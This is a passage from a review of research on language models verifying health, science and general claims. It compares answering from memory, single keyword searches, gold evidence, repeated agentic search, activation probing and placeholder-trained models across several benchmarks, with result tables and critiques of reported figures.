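| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 105 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
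| HealthFC (health claims from the public) | 73 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| HealthVer | 510 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| PubHealth | 974 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The abstracts helped most on claims drawn from research abstracts and slightly lowered scores on PubHealth. Both PubHealth scores are worse than random guessing, so the models probably used the labels differently from the dataset.

Deka and Singh found no cases in which the search returned the abstract that a SciFact claim came from, yet SciFact scores rose. A count of exactly zero suggests that the two collections number their papers differently, which would hide any matches. The search may also have raised scores by returning other studies of the same question.

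With gold evidence, the three models averaged 0.65 over all the claims, compared with 0.33 from memory and 0.34 with PubMed abstracts. The models could evidently use good evidence. For PubHealth claims, however, the gold evidence probably comes from the fact-check itself, which often states the verdict.

The best system that was given only the claim was BioBERT, which Deka and Singh had fine-tuned on claims without evidence. It had a macro-F1 of 0.56 and an accuracy of 60%, compared with 49% for always answering "supports". More than half of the claims are from PubHealth, so this is the closest thing to a claim-only baseline for that dataset. BioBERT is a small model from before 2020 and can't contain much information about recent health news, so it probably relied heavily on how the claims sound. Adding PubMed abstracts made a right verdict wrong for 28% of the claims and a wrong verdict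 right for about 14%.

Retrieval works better when the collection is certain to contain the answer. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), models searched the UK government guidance that PubHealthBench's questions come from. Their multiple-choice scores rose substantially, and smaller open models with retrieval matched or beat larger ones without it. For a claim about who must avoid a drug, the official drug label would be a similarly good source.

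### Nine systems on four datasets

In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues published a comparison of nine systems on four datasets. Only one, SciFact, covers medicine and biology. ClimateCheck pairs social-media claims about climate science with a collection of 394,269 research abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia. AVeriTeC pairs general claims from fact-checking websites with evidence from the open web.

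The nine systems were random guessing, two word-counting classifiers, two fine-tuned small language models, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the two best entries (AIC CTU and Sanctuary) in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC. The table gives the macro-F1 of most of them.

| System | Sees | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
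| Word-counting classifier | Claim | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | Claim | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Claim | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Claim and search results | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| AIC CTU | Claim and search results | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Sanctuary | Claim and search results | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Sanctuary was by far the best system on SciFact, with a macro-F1 of 0.70, but it fell to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, where a program that only counts words did much better. Sanctuary's score fell partly because its search found fewer of the relevant abstracts. Its top five results included 65% of them on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck. People on social media use different language from climate scientists. One ClimateCheck claim, as Usmanova and colleagues paraphrase it, begins with "LOL", ends with a hashtag,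 and shares no words with the abstract that supports it.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. Sanctuary's published scores for the three labels on ClimateCheck are 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37, so its macro-F1 should be their average, 0.51, rather than the reported 0.31. On SciFact, the reported macro-F1 matches the average. Llama 3.1 70B has the same discrepancy on ClimateCheck. Its reported score drops from 0.45 to 0.32 when it gets search results, but its label scores imply a rise from 0.45 to 0.50. It is therefore unclear whether search results hurt this model on ClimateCheck. They hurt the smaller Llama model by either calculation.

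Usmanova and colleagues also replaced the search results with gold evidence, which raised the accuracy of the two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points. They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which is convincing for AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER. On SciFact, part of the gain may come from empty evidence fields, which reveal the label "not enough information". HealthVer would allow a cleaner test because its inconclusive claims also come with evidence, as *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* notes.

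The ClimateCheck results are the hardest to reconcile with their conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B was 54% accurate there when given only the claim. With search results it was 34.5% accurate, and gold evidence added 15 points. If the last two figures are right, the best possible evidence raised accuracy to only about 50%, so better search could not have made up the difference.

### Claude Opus 4.8 with three kinds of input

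Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. In a small test, Usmanova and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8's performance from memory, with gold evidence, and with keyword-search results.

| What the model received | 63 general claims (AVeriTeC) | 55 climate claims (ClimateCheck) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 51 right (81.0%) | 38 right (69.1%) |
| Claim and keyword-search results | 24 right (38.1%) | 33 right (60.0%) |
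| Claim and gold evidence | 55 right (87.3%) | 39 right (70.9%) |

The model got only one more climate claim and four more general claims right with gold evidence than from memory, and neither gain is statistically significant. Even if the only changes on the general claims were four from wrong to right, the p-value would be 0.125. The model got five fewer climate claims right with search results than from memory, which could also be due to chance.

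The loss of 27 general claims may have occurred because poor evidence displaced knowledge that the model had, or because the model followed its instructions. The study's prompts define "not enough information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide. A model that receives three irrelevant passages and follows that definition should choose this label, even if it knows that the claim is false. Its answer would then be marked wrong because AVeriTeC labels the claim as false. Usmanova and colleagues don't report which labels Opus chose, but they found that language models often overused "not enough information" when the evidence was only loosely related to the claim.

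The Llama results fit this explanation. Keyword-search results raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the full AVeriTeC test set from 64% to 71%, so the older model did far better with such results than Opus did on its sample. Nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's claims are labeled "refuted", so a model that leans toward that label will often be right even when the evidence is useless, unlike one that carefully answers "not enough information". A fairer test of displacement would have the model judge whether the claim is true and allow it to disregard the search results.

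### What a high score from memory means

If Opus correctly judges 81% of general claims without retrieved evidence, its training data may have contained the relevant facts or the published fact-checks themselves, or the wording of the claims may indicate whether they are true.

Wording alone can't explain Opus's macro-F1 of 0.69 on its AVeriTeC sample, since the word-counting classifier scored only 0.37 on AVeriTeC. Contamination is harder to exclude, because AVeriTeC has been public since 2023 and its claims come from fact-checks that were online before that. It also has two rare labels, for too little evidence and for conflicting evidence, on which most of the other systems scored below 0.25. If the sample of 63 claims includes both labels, Opus must have got some of these claims right to reach 0.69. The labels depend on what a fact-checker managed to find, so having seen the fact-check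 would help a model predict them much more than general knowledge of the subject would.

Opus scored about the same as the classifier on ClimateCheck, so clues in the wording could still explain its score there. Claims first made after the model's training ended would be a better test of what it knows, because the training data could not have included verdicts on them.

### Searching more than once

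Keyword search poorly represents how current chatbots look things up. In the test of Opus, a program ranked documents by the words they shared with the claim, and the model saw the top three. A person who got three useless results would try other search terms.

Usmanova and colleagues tested a version in which Opus could ask for a second round of results, though two rounds are still few. Opus used this option for about a quarter of the general claims and got 30 of the 63 right, compared with 24 with one search. On the climate claims it got 31 right, two fewer than with one search.

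Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested agents that search repeatedly. They wrote 718 claims from expert-maintained databases. One claim is that the enzyme CSK directly activates another enzyme, SRC. Each claim's label reflects the current view of the database's curators rather than a single abstract. All the systems in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose agents, and ProClaim is the researchers' own system. The agents could search scientific papers but not the web. The table covers the 406 claims from two molecular biology databases, and its percentages were calculated from the published figures.

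| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 55% | 19% | 25% |
| One search, five abstracts | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| Claude Code | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Codex | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| ProClaim | 78% | 15% | 7% |

With five abstracts from a single search, Sonnet abstained less often and gave almost twice as many wrong answers as it did from memory. The abstracts apparently made it more willing to answer without helping it answer correctly. The agents gave many more right answers than the model did from memory, and about as many wrong answers or fewer. When Sonnet received a database curator's reference abstract for each claim, it was right on only 60% of the claims, because an expert's overall view of a claim may depend on several studies.

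The comparison may slightly understate how well models verify claims from memory. Many of the false claims in one of the databases are interactions that curators listed in 2020 and later rejected. A model that had learned the older list would get these claims wrong because the list had changed.

For the other three parts of the test, Ai and colleagues removed claims that a model could answer from memory, so memory scores there are low by design. Agents also did badly on one of those parts, which has 85 claims about nuclear physics. Claude Code and Codex abstained on about 60% of these claims and were right on about 20%. ProClaim did best, with 52% right, but always answering "supports" would have scored 91%, because 77 of the claims are true.

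How a system presents the evidence also affects its accuracy. ProClaim keeps a list of facts outside the model's prompt and records each fact's source and whether it supports or refutes the claim. After each round of searching, a small classifier estimates whether the list is sufficient. Ai and colleagues tested Sonnet on a sample of 200 claims, giving it the same papers in different forms. Sonnet was right on 77% of the claims with the list of facts, 70% with the full text and 65% with the abstracts.

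### Checking medical answers

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues published a classification of what goes wrong when a model checks medical advice against search results. They used language models' answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy. Clinicians had marked false statements in these answers. A program split the answers into single claims and searched MEDIC for each one.

Five clinicians rechecked 225 sentences that others had marked as false and kept only 86 as errors. With the best search method, GPT-5.4 caught 22 of those 86 (25.6%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 139 sentences. An error counts as missed if the model did not label it "refuted", even if it answered that there was no evidence. In 38 of the 86 sentences (44%), GPT-5.4 labeled every claim "supported".

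To find out why, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 200 passages from each of four search methods. The table shows the share of passages that passed each test for the best overall method and for MedCPT, a search model trained on medical text.

| Test | Best method (Qwen3) | MedCPT |
|---|---|---|
| Directly about the drug or condition in the claim | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| About the same patients or circumstances | 27% | 7.5% |
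| From a reliable source | 53.5% | 38% |
| Affirms or contradicts the claim | 42% | 18.5% |
| Complete enough to understand | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| **All five** | **14.5%** | **2%** |

Each claim came with ten passages, so a rate of 14.5% would still leave one or two per claim, on average, that pass every test. With MedCPT, most claims would have no such passages. The most common fault was that a passage covered the wrong group of patients, such as adults in general when the claim was about pregnant women.

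Good passages can still be difficult to use. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, and a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. To compare the two, a model has to assume a typical weight and multiply. For a 70 kg adult, the passage's dose is 350 to 700 mg, which agrees with the claim.

Opus 4.7 also graded the models' reasoning at six steps, from choosing passages to stating a label. It found no fault in 89% of GPT-5.4's explanations. The most common fault, in 6.4% of them, was treating evidence as a refutation when it didn't contradict the claim. Mistral Small 3, an older model, gave faultless explanations only 64% of the time, but it caught 30 of the 86 errors, more than GPT-5.4 did. Huang and colleagues attribute this mostly to luck. If they are right, the number of errors a model catches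 is a poor measure of how well it reads evidence.

Searching Google instead of MEDIC lowered the number of errors caught from 22 to 15, and searching Google Scholar lowered it to 13. More reasoning effort didn't help either. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking claims against retrieved evidence has fundamental limits in open-ended medical settings. This conclusion is too strong, because they searched only once for each claim, using the claim itself as the query. Agents that search repeatedly might do better, as they did on Ai and colleagues' claims, but nobody appears to have tried them on these medical answers.

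### Checking claims without a search

If poor search results can make a model's verdicts worse, researchers could instead find better ways to read its memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* proposes one such method, INTRA, and compares it with web search on nine datasets of general claims.

INTRA checks a claim by reading the activations in the middle third of the model's layers while the model processes the claim, instead of asking the model for a verdict. In each layer, it combines the activations for all the words into one list of numbers, giving more weight to the more informative words. A simple classifier turns each list into a probability that the claim is true, and INTRA then takes a weighted sum of these probabilities. The researchers trained INTRA on claims about Wikipedia subjects.

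The score is the percent chance that a method rates a false claim as more doubtful than a true one, so guessing would score 50. The first three rows are averages over three small models.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking a small model | 72.0 |
| Asking a small model, with five Google results | 77.5 |
| INTRA | 73.3 |
| Asking GPT-4.1 | 84.0 |

Web search helped the small models more than INTRA did on average, although the two tied on Llama 3.1 8B, where INTRA took about a twentieth of the time. GPT-4.1 did better from memory than the small models did with web search. Retrieval may therefore help large models less, at least on general claims well covered in their training data. It could help more with rare medical facts, which even large models may lack.

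### Training a model to rely on the text

The opposite approach is to train a model that remembers less. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, events and similar things in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A model trained this way learns how sentences work but has little chance to learn facts about the people and things whose names were replaced. The researchers also trained an ordinary version of each model on the original text and fine-tuned both versions for each task.

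The models trained on placeholders could answer hardly any factual questions without evidence, but they did better than ordinary models when given it. The table shows the F1 scores of two 1.7-billion-parameter models on general claims, split by whether the search results included the right passage.

| Training text | Right passage found | Right passage missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1 | 54.3 |
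| With placeholders | 89.4 | 62.7 |

The advantage was larger when the right passage was missing. The model with placeholders also abstained more often, on 20% of claims instead of 13%. It probably guessed less because the placeholders left it nothing to recall.

It is uncertain whether this would work for health and science. The models were tiny by current standards and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Cohen and colleagues also mainly hid the kinds of names that appear in the news. To suppress memories of medical findings, they would have to hide the names of drugs, proteins and diseases as well. But a model trained that way couldn't connect a study of troponin levels with a claim about heart injury, because it wouldn't have learned what troponin is.
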